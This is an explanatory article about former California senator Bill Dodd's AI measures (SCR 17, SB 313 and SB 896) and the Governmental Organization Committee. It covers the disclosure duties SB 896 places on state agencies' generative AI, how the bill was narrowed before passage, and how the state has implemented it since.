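# Bill Dodd, California's Senate Governmental Organization Committee and the SB 896 law on state use of generative AI

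## Who is Bill Dodd, and what did he do about AI before SB 896?

Bill Dodd is a Democratic politician from Napa, in northern California, who served in the California State Senate from December 2016 to December 2024. His main contribution to AI policy was writing SB 896, the Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act, which governs how state agencies use generative AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2024. Dodd also chaired the Senate's Governmental Organization Committee (the G.O. Committee), which in 2024 heard SB 1047, a far more contested bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on the same day he signed SB 896.

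Generative AI (GenAI), such as ChatGPT, produces new text, images, audio or video that resembles its training data. Older kinds of AI mostly score or sort, such as by flagging a tax return or ranking a loan applicant. State agencies use both, and some of Dodd's measures applied to generative AI while others applied to the older kinds.

Dodd, a Napa native born in 1956, ran a water treatment company before he went into politics. He joined the Napa County Board of Supervisors in 2000 and stayed for fourteen years. He was a registered Republican until 2013, when he became a Democrat, describing himself as a fiscal conservative who agreed with Democrats on most social issues. He won an Assembly seat in 2014 and a Senate seat two years later, beating another Democrat, Mariko Yamada, with 58% of the vote. He left the Senate on 2 December 2024, and Christopher Cabaldon succeeded him.

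### The Governmental Organization Committee

The G.O. Committee is an odd place to look for AI policy. *Welcome to the Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization*, the committee's web page from the 2015–16 session, lists its jurisdiction as horse racing, gambling, alcohol, the National Guard, disaster response and the use of state land. That jurisdiction has changed over the decades. The committee once handled bills on judges and public employees, and took on gambling, alcohol and disasters later, according to the Online Archive of California's *Inventory of the California State Senate Governmental Organization Committee Records*.

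AI isn't on the list. But "state government organization" is, and that seems to be how the AI bills got in. A bill that creates an office inside the Department of Technology (CDT), which oversees the state's information technology, or that tells every agency how to use some piece of software, is a bill about how the state runs itself. The committee never had the subject to itself, though. Thomas Umberg, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, told a hearing in February 2024 that his own committee had jurisdiction over AI legislation "for the most part". (The transcript is in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024), part of a legislative database that the nonprofit newsroom runs.)

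Both are policy committees, which judge a bill on its merits before anyone considers its cost. The Senate Rules Committee assigns each new bill to one or more of them. If they approve a bill that would cost the state money, it goes to the Appropriations Committee. That committee puts costly bills on a holding list called the suspense file, then later considers them together and passes, amends or stops each one. Bills that get through committee go to a vote of the full Senate, and those that pass go through much the same steps in the Assembly before reaching the governor.

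A policy committee's chair runs the agenda, calls the votes and decides how long to hold a roll call open for absent members. The session of 11 April 2023, in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2023), is a fair example of the job. Dodd had 14 bills listed and too few senators for a quorum, so he started the meeting as a subcommittee, then had his Republican vice chair, Scott Wilk, preside while he presented a bill to another committee. He later returned to the chair and worked through the votes, going back to some bills several times as members arrived. The chair has only one vote, and a bill needed eight to pass. One of Dodd's own bills, on alcohol law, had seven after its first roll call.

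Steve Padilla, a San Diego Democrat, chaired the committee after Dodd left. He congratulated his successor, Susan Rubio, at a meeting on 13 January 2026, according to CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2026). Her appointment was part of a wider reshuffle, most of which took effect on 1 February 2026. KEYT's *State Senate Leader Monique Limón announces next session's committee assignments* (2025) reported the reshuffle in December 2025. The roster in the Office of Sen. Monique Limón's *Senate Leader Limón Announces Leadership and Committee Membership Appointments* lists separate committees for emergency management and for privacy, digital technologies and consumer protection. Cabaldon, who holds Dodd's old seat, chairs the latter. An AI bill like Dodd's would now probably go to that committee as well.

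### A resolution that ChatGPT wrote

Dodd introduced his first AI measure, Senate Concurrent Resolution 17 (SCR 17), on 30 January 2023. ChatGPT wrote the text. His staff gave the chatbot a White House web page and a one-sentence prompt asking for a resolution reaffirming California's commitment to five principles on that page, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SCR 17 (Dodd)* (2023). A concurrent resolution states a position of both houses. It does not go to the governor and places no duty on any agency or company. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Concurrent Resolution No. 17* (2023), commits lawmakers to "examining and implementing" the principles in their own legislation and policies.

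The principles come from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a white paper that President Biden's Office of Science and Technology Policy issued in October 2022. They are:

- Safe and effective systems. Developers should consult the people a system will affect, test it before use and keep monitoring it. The Blueprint's cautionary case is a model for predicting sepsis that hundreds of hospitals adopted; it did worse than its designer claimed and wore staff out with false alarms.
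- Algorithmic discrimination protections. Designers should check for unjustified differences in treatment by race, sex, disability and so on. One health care algorithm gave Black patients lower need scores than white patients with similar numbers of chronic conditions.
- Data privacy. A system should collect only the data it strictly needs, and people should have a say in what happens to theirs.
- Notice and explanation. People should know when an automated system is in use, and how and why it contributed to a decision about them.
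- Human alternatives, consideration and fallback. People should be able to opt out where appropriate and reach a person who can fix mistakes. In one case hospital software mixed up a woman's medication history with her dog's, and doctors were afraid to override it.

The Assembly committee's analyst thought the last of these might be the most controversial, because the usual reason to automate a task is to avoid paying people to do it.

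The Blueprint is non-binding and contains no model law. It applies only to automated systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services. The analyst explains that a chatbot that assists a doctor with a diagnosis would count, while one that helps write a press release would not. Dodd's office had used AI to write the press release for SCR 17. "It even had my own quotes that I never said," he told *The Press Democrat*, in an interview GovTech ran as *Bill Would Align State With Federal AI Principles, Create New Office*.

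The analyst also repeated the drafting exercise in June 2023 with newer chatbots. ChatGPT, by then running on GPT-4, restated the five principles correctly. Google's Bard replaced them with five others, including fairness and accountability, and attributed those to the White House. Someone who knew the source would catch the error immediately, but it shows a risk for any office considering drafting this way.

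The Senate passed SCR 17 by 33–0 on 17 February 2023 (LegiScan, *CA SCR17*, 2023), and the Assembly adopted it by unanimous voice vote on 14 August. Dodd's press release, published by Contra Costa News as *Legislature Adopts Sen. Dodd’s Groundbreaking AI Resolution* (2023), called it the nation's first AI-drafted resolution. Local News Matters (2023) attributed that claim to his office, while GovTech's *State Legislature Adopts Resolution on AI ... Drafted by AI* repeated it as fact.

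The claim by Dodd's office that SCR 17 was the first AI-written resolution to be adopted is wrong as stated. Stateline's *What is artificial intelligence?* (2023) reports that Hawaii state senator Chris Lee had ChatGPT write a resolution on the benefits and risks of AI, introduced it in March without changing a word, and saw it adopted in April, four months before California finished adopting SCR 17. SCR 17 was not the first to be introduced either. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Rep Lieu Introduces First Federal Legislation Ever Written by Artificial Intelligence* (2023) announced that Lieu, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles County, had put a ChatGPT-written resolution before the US House on 26 January, four days before Dodd introduced his, though this alone doesn't refute a claim about adoption.

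SCR 17 may still have been the first AI-written resolution to pass one house of a state legislature, or to pass both, though Dodd's office claimed neither. California's Senate had approved it before Lee introduced the Hawaii Senate's *Urging Congress to Begin a Discussion Considering the Benefits and Risks* (2023), which is a resolution of one chamber.

### SB 313 and the Office of Artificial Intelligence

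On 6 February 2023, a week after SCR 17, Dodd introduced SB 313, a bill that would have had legal force. It would have created an Office of Artificial Intelligence inside CDT, with the "power and authority necessary" to guide how state agencies design and use automated systems. The office's job would have been to make sure those systems complied with privacy and civil liberties law and to minimize bias. In April Dodd added two duties that applied only to GenAI. An agency that used GenAI to communicate directly with someone, online or by phone, would have had to clearly tell that person it was doing so, and to explain on its website how to reach a human. CalMatters' *SB 313* (2023) gives the full text and history.

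These duties turned two of the Blueprint's principles, notice and human alternatives, into statute. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 313 (Dodd)* (2023) made that connection and called the bill's approach modest, which seems right because SB 313 named no prohibited uses and set no penalties. The bill also did not apply to private companies, although Dodd told *The Press Democrat* that he wanted more of the same transparency from them and regarded notice from state agencies as a first step.

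Both policy committees passed the bill, G.O. by 12–0 on 11 April and Judiciary by 11–0 a week later. CDT estimated that the new office would need $1.6 million and four positions in its first year, and $2.2 million and eight positions each year after that. The Appropriations Committee put the bill on the suspense file on 1 May and held it there on 18 May. It formally died on 1 February 2024. The bill's history lists no reason for the decision to hold it, and the sums were small by California standards, so saying that cost alone killed it would be a guess.

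Other AI bills did not become law either. The Judiciary Committee's analyst counted four from 2019 that failed in the Assembly or Senate Appropriations Committee, three of them on the state's own use of AI. A fifth, AB 594, would have had CDT write guidelines for AI in state government, but Newsom vetoed it as unnecessary.

### The governor's order

Four months after SB 313 stalled, Newsom took up much of the same subject without a statute. His Executive Order N-12-23, of September 2023, told state agencies to study GenAI and prepare to buy and use it. As the officials in charge described it to Dodd's committee the following February, the order called for:

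- a report on the benefits and risks of GenAI in state government, which the Government Operations Agency released in November 2023;
- a "sandbox" at CDT, meaning a secure computing environment, walled off from the state's working systems, for trying out GenAI tools;
- an inventory of AI uses, to align with one that a 2023 law, AB 302, required for high-risk automated decision systems;
- guidelines on buying and using GenAI, and on its effects on vulnerable communities;
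- an assessment of the risks to critical infrastructure;
- pilot projects, and training for state workers;
- a partnership with UC Berkeley and Stanford to advise on the work.

By then the state had invited bids for five trials. Two concerned road safety and traffic, and the others concerned a tax call center, translating public benefits information, and the paperwork of health facility inspections. Liana Bailey-Crimmins, the director of CDT, said the trials would use only data that was already public. Vendors were to start testing in March or April 2024 and finish within six months.

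The order did not create the permanent office that Dodd had wanted, and a later governor could withdraw the order. Dodd responded with SB 896. An early version of the bill would have put much of the order into law.

### The hearing of February 2024

SB 896 was already waiting in the G.O. Committee when Dodd and Padilla, who then chaired a budget subcommittee, held a joint hearing on 21 February 2024. No bill was up for a vote. Dodd opened by ranking AI alongside the printing press, the industrial revolution, the computer and the internet, and noted that California had 35 of the world's top 50 AI firms. He also warned that AI could act as "a mirror", reflecting and amplifying human prejudice where people deployed it without guardrails.

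That passage closely follows the California Senate Governmental Organization Committee's *California at the Forefront* (2024), the background paper for the day. The paper also lists two dangers that Dodd didn't mention: bad actors who use AI to cause harm, and "unintended, emergent capabilities" that people could misuse. He may have been short of time, but SB 1047, introduced that month, was about those dangers.

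The witnesses repeatedly discussed how little the government knew about what it was buying. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who also works on AI systems with public agencies, said that fewer than 1% of people with AI doctorates go into public service. He wanted California to train its existing staff, bring in specialists for a year or two at a time, widen access to computing power, and set up a system for reporting AI failures like the ones for drugs and medical devices. Ho also said that AI systems change over time, so a buyer can't write every requirement into the contract at the start. Umberg said he had spent three or four years in litigation with the software company SAP over a failed state payroll system, facing people who earned three times as much as the state's own staff.

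Addie Cooke of Google Cloud, which sells these systems to governments, also asked the Legislature to fund agencies' oversight work. She warned against letting state employees use consumer chatbots. She pointed to a chatbot that Google had supplied to New York's labor department as a good example. It answered questions about unemployment claims but made no decisions on them, and it had handled more than 128,000 claim-specific inquiries since August 2021.

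Annette Bernhardt, who studies technology and work at UC Berkeley, argued that public employees should be involved before an agency decides what to buy, because they would see the failures first. She wanted unions to have the right to bargain over new technology. She also urged the senators to look beyond GenAI, because workplaces use it alongside much simpler software. Samantha Gordon of the advocacy group TechEquity Collaborative supported this last point during public comment, describing how an algorithm in Michigan had led to nearly 40,000 people being falsely accused of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015. A law limited to GenAI would not have covered that algorithm, which was in use years before ChatGPT.

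Witnesses disagreed more about how to write rules. Michael Karanicolas, who directed a technology law institute at UCLA, wanted stricter transparency and ethics standards for government than for business, with different rules for different uses. Ho worried about rules that would entrench the biggest developers, and said evidence that chatbots could help someone make a bioweapon had been "paper thin". Scott Wiener, the San Francisco senator behind SB 1047, replied that models would become dramatically more powerful in the next few years and that legislators should get ahead of the risks.

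Dodd stayed out of that exchange. He asked the two professors what it would take to build AI literacy among public sector leaders and workers, and then what legislators themselves should do, given that they were "jack of all trades and masters of none". Karanicolas said legislators didn't need the expertise themselves as long as they could rely on people who had it. Ho pointed to the European Union's AI Act, whose drafters had not foreseen general-purpose models and had to add provisions for them late in the process. Ho took this as a reason to leave some of the work to expert agencies, which can move faster than a legislature.

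Dodd's remaining question was for Cooke, who had repeatedly mentioned "bound" models. "I don't know what that means," he said. She explained that a bound system draws its answers only from the documents an agency has given it, so one built on labor department records couldn't answer a question about what Taylor Swift was doing next weekend. Dodd had no questions for the state officials, but told them he was very impressed and that their work "gives us a lot of trust in what's going on".

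### Dodd's view of AI

The hearing and the *Press Democrat* interview are the best evidence of what Dodd himself thought, because he was speaking in both. His written statements deserve some caution because his office had put out a release with quotes he never said, but the two kinds of source mostly agree. The statement filed with SCR 17 lists personalized health care and safer, more efficient transport as benefits, and data privacy, cybersecurity and bias as risks. In the interview, he asked whether AI that decides on mortgages and credit cards follows the laws that protect people of color, and said "we can't go backwards" on that progress.

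Dodd proposed ordinary consumer protections for AI. In his statement for SB 313 he compared AI to the car industry, which got speed limits, seatbelts and airbags over the years, and wrote that "safeguards must be added as the risks emerge". He also called for "proactive" policy in that statement, which suggests he did not mean to wait for accidents. His approach still differed from Wiener's. Dodd wanted people to know when they were dealing with a machine and to be able to reach a human, and he wanted someone in state government to be responsible for checking the systems. He did not propose limits on how companies build AI, or mention the possibility of a catastrophe, in any of these statements.

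## What does SB 896 require, and what has the state done under it?

The four-page final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 896* (2024), added four sections to the Government Code, one each for findings, definitions, duties and a disclosure rule. Public.Law's *Government Code section 11549.65* lists their effective date as 1 January 2025. Counsel Stack's *California § 11549.66* (2026) shows no amendment to the disclosure rule since then.

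The findings are the longest part of the law. In them, the Legislature warned that GenAI could bring bioterrorism, cyberattacks, disinformation and discrimination, and declared that the public has a right to know when it is dealing with the state's GenAI. It also urged agencies to consider new rules to protect consumers, patients, passengers and students. The findings are not binding, and nearly all of them are worded with "should". A judge might use them to interpret an unclear duty elsewhere in the law, but someone harmed by a biased state system would still have to sue under a different law.

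### The five duties

The other provisions use "shall", which does bind. There are five duties:

- CDT must update the state's November 2023 benefits and risks report "as needed, to respond to significant developments". It must also consult academics, industry experts and representatives of state employees "as appropriate".
- The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which plans for and responds to disasters, must "as appropriate" analyze how GenAI could threaten critical infrastructure, including threats that could cause mass casualties. The analysis goes to the governor, and a "high-level summary" goes to the Legislature every year.
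- Every state agency must consider where buying and using GenAI could make government more efficient, effective, accessible and equitable.
- Every agency's lawyers must consider how GenAI affects the regulatory issues their agency handles, and recommend updates if appropriate.
- An agency that uses GenAI to communicate directly with people about government services and benefits must disclose this and explain how to reach a human employee.

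The duties to "consider" require very little. An agency director could comply by spending ten minutes on whether GenAI would help and deciding that it wouldn't. A director who never thought about it would be breaking the law, but nobody outside the agency could tell, because the law doesn't require a written record. The lawyers' duty is also hard to check, because legal advice to an agency is usually confidential.

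CDT's duty to update the report is a bit firmer because outsiders can at least dispute whether a development is significant, though CDT still decides when an update is needed.

The Cal OES duty is harder to interpret. The analysis is due only "as appropriate", but the summary "shall be submitted annually", with no qualifier. On a lenient reading, Cal OES owes no summary if it sees no need for an analysis. On a stricter reading, it can choose the analysis's depth and the sectors it covers, but must send the Legislature a summary every year. The stricter reading seems to fit the text better, because "annually" would otherwise add almost nothing.

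The law sets no penalty for breaking any of these duties. It doesn't assign any agency to enforce them, create a right for individuals to sue for damages, or require agencies to certify compliance. A court can still order a public body to perform a clear legal duty, which would work best for the disclosure rule because it is specific enough for a judge to check.

### What an agency must disclose

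The required disclaimer must indicate that GenAI generated the communication. Where it goes depends on the medium:

| Medium | Placement of the disclaimer |
|---|---|
| Letters, email and other occasional messages | Prominently at the start of each one |
| Chatbots and other continuous online exchanges | Prominently on display throughout |
| Audio | Spoken at the start and at the end |
| Video | Prominently on display throughout |

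The list omits still images, although the law's definition of GenAI includes systems that make them. In every case the agency must also provide contact details for a human employee, or a link to those details, but it does not have to connect anyone to that employee immediately.

A state agency that pays a benefit might use GenAI to run a chatbot on its website, answer its phones, and draft letters that caseworkers edit.

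SB 896 is easiest to apply to a generative AI chatbot. A disclaimer in the opening message would scroll out of sight, so the agency needs something like a fixed banner, along with a link for reaching a human. An older chatbot that only picks from answers staff wrote in advance would need neither, because it doesn't generate anything.

The law also requires an agency that uses a GenAI voice on the phone to disclose this at the beginning and end of the call. It has no provision for callers who hang up before the second disclaimer, but the agency seems unlikely to be blamed for that. A recording of a person reading menu options is not GenAI and needs no disclaimer.

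The law is unclear about letters that GenAI drafts and a person edits. The disclaimer rule applies when an agency "utilizes GenAI to directly communicate with a person". If a caseworker rewrites half the draft and signs it, the caseworker is arguably the one communicating, and a statement that GenAI generated the letter would be partly false. But the rule expressly covers letters, and if any human edit were enough to avoid it, an agency could change a comma and omit the disclaimer. The sensible reading is probably that a lightly corrected letter needs the disclaimer and a thoroughly rewritten one doesn't, but the law gives no test for the cases in between.

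CDT has since narrowed this gap through its own rules in the State Administrative Manual's *Artificial Intelligence Introduction*. They require disclosure for content that GenAI "created or substantially altered" and include a sample disclaimer with the words "in whole or in part". That wording fits the edited letter much better. A caseworker who wrote the letter and had GenAI fix the grammar would probably still be exempt, though CDT's GenAI policy doesn't define "substantially". The rules also go further than the statute by requiring a way to opt out of GenAI and speak to a real person. The California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* uses the "substantially altered" test too. However, CDT could change its administrative rules without going back to the Legislature.

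Much of what the agency does with AI falls outside the statute's disclosure rule altogether:

- A GenAI memo that summarizes a case file for a supervisor. It doesn't communicate with a member of the public.
- A tool that scores claims for likely fraud and generates no message. The claimant need not hear about the score under SB 896, even if it leads staff to demand more documents.
- A chatbot run by a county welfare office, because the duty falls on state agencies and departments.
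- A message to a company. The law defines "person" as a natural person.

SB 896 probably doesn't cover the California State University either. The Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *State agencies* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, explains that the Government Code's general definition of "state agency" excludes the university unless a section explicitly includes it. SB 896 doesn't mention the university.

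### What has happened since 2025

The California Department of Technology (CDT) issued rules that took effect on 20 February 2025, seven weeks after the law did. Its *Technology Letter 25-01* (2025) cites SB 896 as one of the reasons for them. Beyond disclosure, the rules require agencies to rate a contract's GenAI risk as low, moderate or high before awarding it, and to consult CDT if the rating is moderate or high. Technology contractors must tell the state if they plan to supply GenAI or use it for important parts of the work. Executive branch employees may not enter confidential data into commercial GenAI tools, and a human must verify any GenAI output that informs a decision. The risk assessment applies to all purchases by default, so CDT exempted items such as staplers, pens and mops.

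Only some of this is due to SB 896. The letter from the California Department of Technology (CDT) also cites the governor's order and two other laws, one on training data and one on definitions. The risk assessment seems to owe more to the order, since CDT's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025) states that it aligns with the order and a federal risk framework. The disclosure rule is the clearest case of SB 896 changing state policy, because CDT's version cites the statute directly.

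The rules are still in force. The State Administrative Manual's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Policy Introduction* (2025) still cited the disclosure section in June 2026, and the manual's *Acceptable Use of GenAI* (2026) shows that CDT revised the policy on employees' use of GenAI in February 2026. It is harder to judge how well agencies follow the rules. The risk assessment form is labeled "Confidential and Exempt", so the public probably can't see how an agency rated a given tool.

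The state's record is weaker on the benefits and risks report, for which no public update can be found. In July 2026, the state's web page of GenAI studies, the State of California's *Reports*, still listed only the State of California's *Benefits and Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence Report* (2023) on this subject. The California Government Operations Agency's *Supporting a GenAI-ready State Workforce* (2025) still builds on the 2023 version, and CDT's August 2025 risk form links to it.

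CDT could answer that the state has published newer work on narrower questions, including December 2024 guidelines on how GenAI affects vulnerable communities. But it would struggle to argue that nothing significant had happened. Governor Newsom wrote in *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) that the "rapid development and adoption of GenAI" since his 2023 order presented novel opportunities and posed new risks, among them mass surveillance and manipulation of information. That is very close to the law's trigger for an update. Because the law says "as needed", CDT may not be in breach, but a 2023 report on GenAI is now badly out of date.

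Cal OES had started its infrastructure work before SB 896 passed. In his signing message, included in the California Air Resources Board's *Senate Bill 896 (Dodd, Bill), Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act*, Newsom wrote that Cal OES had been working with frontier model companies, the developers of the most capable AI models, to analyze risks to energy infrastructure. It had also brought power providers together to share information about threats and security strategies. He directed it to assess water infrastructure in the coming year and communications shortly afterwards. The timetable comes only from the governor's instruction, because the statute names no sectors.

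On the stricter reading of the law, Cal OES owed the Legislature one summary for 2025 and another for 2026. Neither appears to be public. Cal OES may still have written them, since the law requires it to submit the summaries to the Legislature but doesn't require it to publish them. Legislators were aware of the duty, because the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed it as existing law in a 2025 analysis of another bill, SB 833. Without the summaries, an outsider can't tell whether the water and communications studies took place.

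There also seems to be no public survey of whether state chatbots carry the disclaimer. The most prominent one to check is AskCA, a GenAI assistant for finding state and local services, which Newsom opened to volunteer testers in September 2026. The Governor of California's *Government, made easier* (2026) explains that the state's Office of Data and Innovation built AskCA's knowledge base with Anthropic's Claude model, and that more than 100 general users and more than 140 wildfire survivors and recovery leaders took part in early research and testing. An outside group designed tests of whether AskCA gives accurate answers from legitimate government sources. SB 896 clearly applies to a tool like this and has no exemption for pilots. The accuracy tests don't show whether AskCA carries the disclaimer, so someone would have to check its screens.

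### The inventory of high-risk systems

The G.O. Committee also receives a yearly report on the state's use of AI under a separate law, AB 302, which Dodd didn't write. The California Department of Technology (CDT) must survey state agencies about their "high-risk automated decision systems" and send the results to the G.O. Committee and the Assembly's privacy committee, according to CDT's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The requirement runs until 2029. A system is high-risk, whether or not it uses GenAI, if it assists or replaces human judgment in decisions with a "legal or similarly significant effect", such as those on housing, education, jobs, credit, health care or criminal justice. The law covers the California State University but not the University of California, the Legislature or the courts, according to the text in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024).

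For the first inventory, the California Department of Technology contacted 204 agencies, and none of the 198 that replied reported a high-risk system (*High-Risk Automated Decision System*, 2025). This was hard to believe because, as CalMatters (2025) pointed out, California uses algorithms to predict whether incarcerated people will commit more crimes, and had used predictive technology to deny unemployment benefits to 600,000 people. The corrections department and the Employment Development Department, which pays those benefits, had both answered the survey.

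The second inventory came out in June 2026, more than five months after it was due. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) reported that it included systems the state had failed to report the year before. In the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), four agencies account for eight systems, six of them in use:

- The corrections department has three, which assess people in prison and on parole. One gives a score from 1 to 5 for the likelihood of a felony arrest within three years of release to parole. A score of 5 bars someone from certain community reentry programs and brings closer parole supervision. The department can't change an automated score, so anyone who disputes theirs must appeal to the county that supplied the criminal history.
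- The California State University has two. One flags possible cheating in online exams. The other estimates whether AI wrote a student's essay, and the university's own entry acknowledges studies that found false positives, especially for non-native English writers.
- The Employment Development Department uses a Thomson Reuters tool that sorts unemployment claims by fraud risk. Its data include criminal records and phone locations. The department reports that a human reviews all of its output.
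- The Department of Cannabis Control is developing a tool that uses an OpenAI product to judge whether cannabis packaging might attract children.
- One California State University campus tried a custom GPT for screening job applicants and dropped it in October 2025.

This is a large improvement on zero, but the method probably still misses some high-risk systems, because it is better at removing wrongly reported systems than at finding unreported ones. Each agency decides for itself whether a system is high-risk, and CDT then interviews the agencies that reported one. Six agencies withdrew seven systems after reassessing them, and CDT agreed every time. Some of those withdrawals look right. The California Science Center, for example, had reported software whose automated features were switched off. But CDT describes no similar interviews with agencies that reported nothing, although those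 agencies could submit a system late.

LAist also noted that the inventory omits the California State University's contract for a version of ChatGPT, and that excluding the courts matters now that those in Los Angeles and Riverside counties are testing an AI tool that drafts orders. Critics who had requested CDT's data from the first survey were harsher, arguing in CalMatters (2026) that transparency rules like this one fail even to let the public know what the government is doing. The second inventory somewhat weakens their argument, since the public learned about six systems in use, though it took two attempts and press coverage of the first.

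Only two of the eight systems, the cannabis tool and the abandoned GPT, use GenAI, so SB 896's disclosure rule doesn't cover the six now in use. Cabaldon, Dodd's successor, proposed a bill to address this gap in February 2026. As introduced, SB 1248 would require a human to review any automated output that points toward denying someone a service, benefit or license before the agency acts on it. It would also require agencies to provide a way to document or disclose a system's use when that use is material to a decision. The G.O. Committee scheduled the bill for a hearing on 24 March 2026. The only inventory the committee had received by then listed no high-risk systems.

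## What was removed from SB 896 before it passed?

Dodd's original bill included rules on automated decision systems, which he removed by amendment in May 2024. In August the Assembly Appropriations Committee removed most of what remained, including guidelines on buying GenAI, an inventory of its high-risk uses and training for state employees. No legislator voted against SB 896 at any stage, and the legislative analyses written between April and August list no opponents.

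### The bill as introduced

Dodd introduced SB 896 on 3 January 2024 as the Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act. Three Democrats and one Republican, Assembly Member Devon Mathis, coauthored it. One of the Democrats, Susan Rubio, now chairs the G.O. Committee. StateScoop's *California ‘AI Accountability Act’ would watch state government, urge private regulations* quotes Dodd's press secretary, Paul Payne, who called the governor's order "a good framework" and wrote that the bill "adds specificity and makes it all state law".

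CalMatters' *SB 896* (2024) has every dated version of the bill. The first version would have turned most of the governor's executive order on generative AI into permanent duties. It also added the disclosure rule, which the order lacked, and a section on automated decision systems.

Under that section, an agency would have had to evaluate any automated decision system for risk before adopting it. If the system was high-risk, the agency would also have had to test it, reduce the risks and get approval from its director or someone the director chose. It would then have had to monitor the system for as long as it used it. The corrections department's parole score and the unemployment fraud tool would both have needed that monitoring. But the section didn't define the "appropriate" testing and mitigation it called for, and it didn't require agencies to publish the results.

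The bill placed no duties on private companies. One of its findings expressed hope that the state's example would encourage businesses to adopt similar safeguards, and Payne confirmed that this was only a recommendation. Local News Matters overstated the text when it reported that the Legislature intended the guidelines to extend to the private sector.

### Through the Senate

Dodd's own Governmental Organization Committee voted 14–0 on 9 April to approve SB 896, with Dodd in favor, and made few changes. The amended text, in LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act* (2024), adds a definition of AI and drops a requirement that every agency consider pilot projects by 1 July of an unspecified year.

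A week later the bill was on the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Consent Calendar* (2024), a list of uncontested bills that a committee approves together. It passed 11–0.

The Senate Appropriations Committee was a bigger obstacle, since SB 313 had failed there a year earlier. Its analyst expected SB 896 to cost four state bodies millions to tens of millions of dollars, and the committee put the bill on the suspense file on 29 April. On 16 May it passed the bill 7–0 with Dodd's amendment, which deleted every requirement on automated decision systems.

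No reason for the deletion appears in the record. Dodd may have offered it to get the bill off the suspense file. He may also have wanted to leave the subject to Padilla's SB 892, which was then before the same committee and would have set standards for state purchases of these systems. One supporter, the advocacy group Oakland Privacy, welcomed the narrower focus on GenAI, although Annette Bernhardt had urged the senators in February to look beyond GenAI.

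The full Senate passed the bill 38–0 on 24 May, again by consent. On 4 June Dodd added the word "Generative" to its title.

### The Assembly makes it stronger

The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, heard the bill on 2 July and passed it 11–0. Its amendments, which appeared in the text of 3 July, made the bill stronger in several ways:

- The California Privacy Protection Agency, the state's privacy regulator, got a role in the benefits and risks report, the guidelines and staff training.
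- The state's test environments for GenAI had to measure job displacement and ways to reduce harm. Pilots also had to follow conditions in that year's budget, which allowed only publicly available data and no personal information about children.
- The analysis of threats to infrastructure became due every two years, and the Legislature would get all of it. Until then the bill had left the timing to the security agencies and sent the analysis only to the governor.
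- The disclosure rule grew to cover letters, email and video. The Senate's version had applied only to contact online or by phone.

The detailed instructions on where to put a disclaimer also date from this hearing. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 896 (Dodd)* (2024), they closely follow AB 3030, Assembly Member Lisa Calderon's bill on GenAI messages from health care providers to patients. The final law kept them almost unchanged, so its most concrete part came more from this committee than from the G.O. Committee.

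In his statement for the hearing, Dodd asked in general terms for fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability while California remained "a world leader in innovation", and called the bill "a first step". The only registered supporters were Oakland Privacy and the nonprofit Secure Justice.

### The cuts of August

The Assembly Appropriations Committee took up the stronger bill on 7 August, and its analyst had much more precise costs:

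- CDT expected to spend about $2.7 million in the first year and $3.9 million a year after that, including 14 new positions. It warned that private employers often paid GenAI specialists two or three times as much as the state.
- The Office of Data and Innovation wanted ten permanent positions, at $1.74 million a year.
- The Privacy Protection Agency asked for $710,000 a year.
- The Air Resources Board, just one of more than 200 agencies that the bill might affect, put its own costs at about $2.5 million in the first year.

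The first three total more than $6 million a year in ongoing costs, nearly three times CDT's estimate for the office that SB 313 would have created. The analyst thought the statewide total might reach tens of millions of dollars a year or more, and noted that the state faced a structural deficit in the tens of billions over the next several years. The bill went onto the suspense file again.

On 15 August the committee passed it 11–0, with four members not voting, and the amended text came out on 19 August. It differs from the July text as follows:

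| Subject | Text of 3 July | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits and risks report | Four agencies produce it, cover listed topics and update it | CDT updates the governor's existing report, guided by three other state bodies |
| Threats to infrastructure | Three security bodies study energy every two years and plan how to assess other sectors | Cal OES studies all critical infrastructure "as appropriate" |
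| Who gets the threat analysis | The governor and the Legislature | The governor; the Legislature gets a yearly summary |
| Guidelines on buying and using GenAI | Required | Gone |
| Guidelines on vulnerable communities | Required | Gone |
| Updates to contract terms | Required as needed | Gone |
| Inventory of high-risk GenAI uses | Due within 60 days of a request, with a senior manager responsible | Gone |
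| Test environments for pilots | Required | Gone |
| Staff training and criteria for effects on the workforce | Required | Gone |
| Privacy Protection Agency | Helps with the report, guidelines and training | No role |
| Agencies consider uses of GenAI | Required | Kept |
| Agency lawyers consider its effects on regulation | Required | Kept |
| Disclosure to the public | All direct GenAI communication with a person | Only communication about government services and benefits |

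The Senate floor analysis of 27 August comes closest to an official explanation. It says the Assembly "significantly narrowed the bill" by removing requirements already listed in the governor's order. Cost probably mattered too, because the committee's job is to weigh it and the amendments removed most of the work that agencies had estimated costs for, but no document gives cost as the reason.

The threat analysis is the only duty that became broader in August. The July text required an analysis for energy and a plan for the other sectors, while the August text required an analysis for all critical infrastructure. The Legislature lost its right to the full analysis but still got more than it would have under the version the Senate passed in May, which gave it nothing. It may have lost that right because of secrecy concerns, since the governor's order already called for a classified briefing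 on these threats.

The Senate's version of SB 896 provided for public recommendations where appropriate. The Assembly removed the word "public" in July, and the final law sends the recommendations to the governor.

The new limit on disclosure is harder to assess. "Government services and benefits" covers most of what people contact an agency about, but the rule might no longer apply to a GenAI email to a job applicant or a GenAI reply to a comment on a proposed regulation. The committee also replaced "clear instructions" for reaching a human with "information", which lets agencies give slightly less help.

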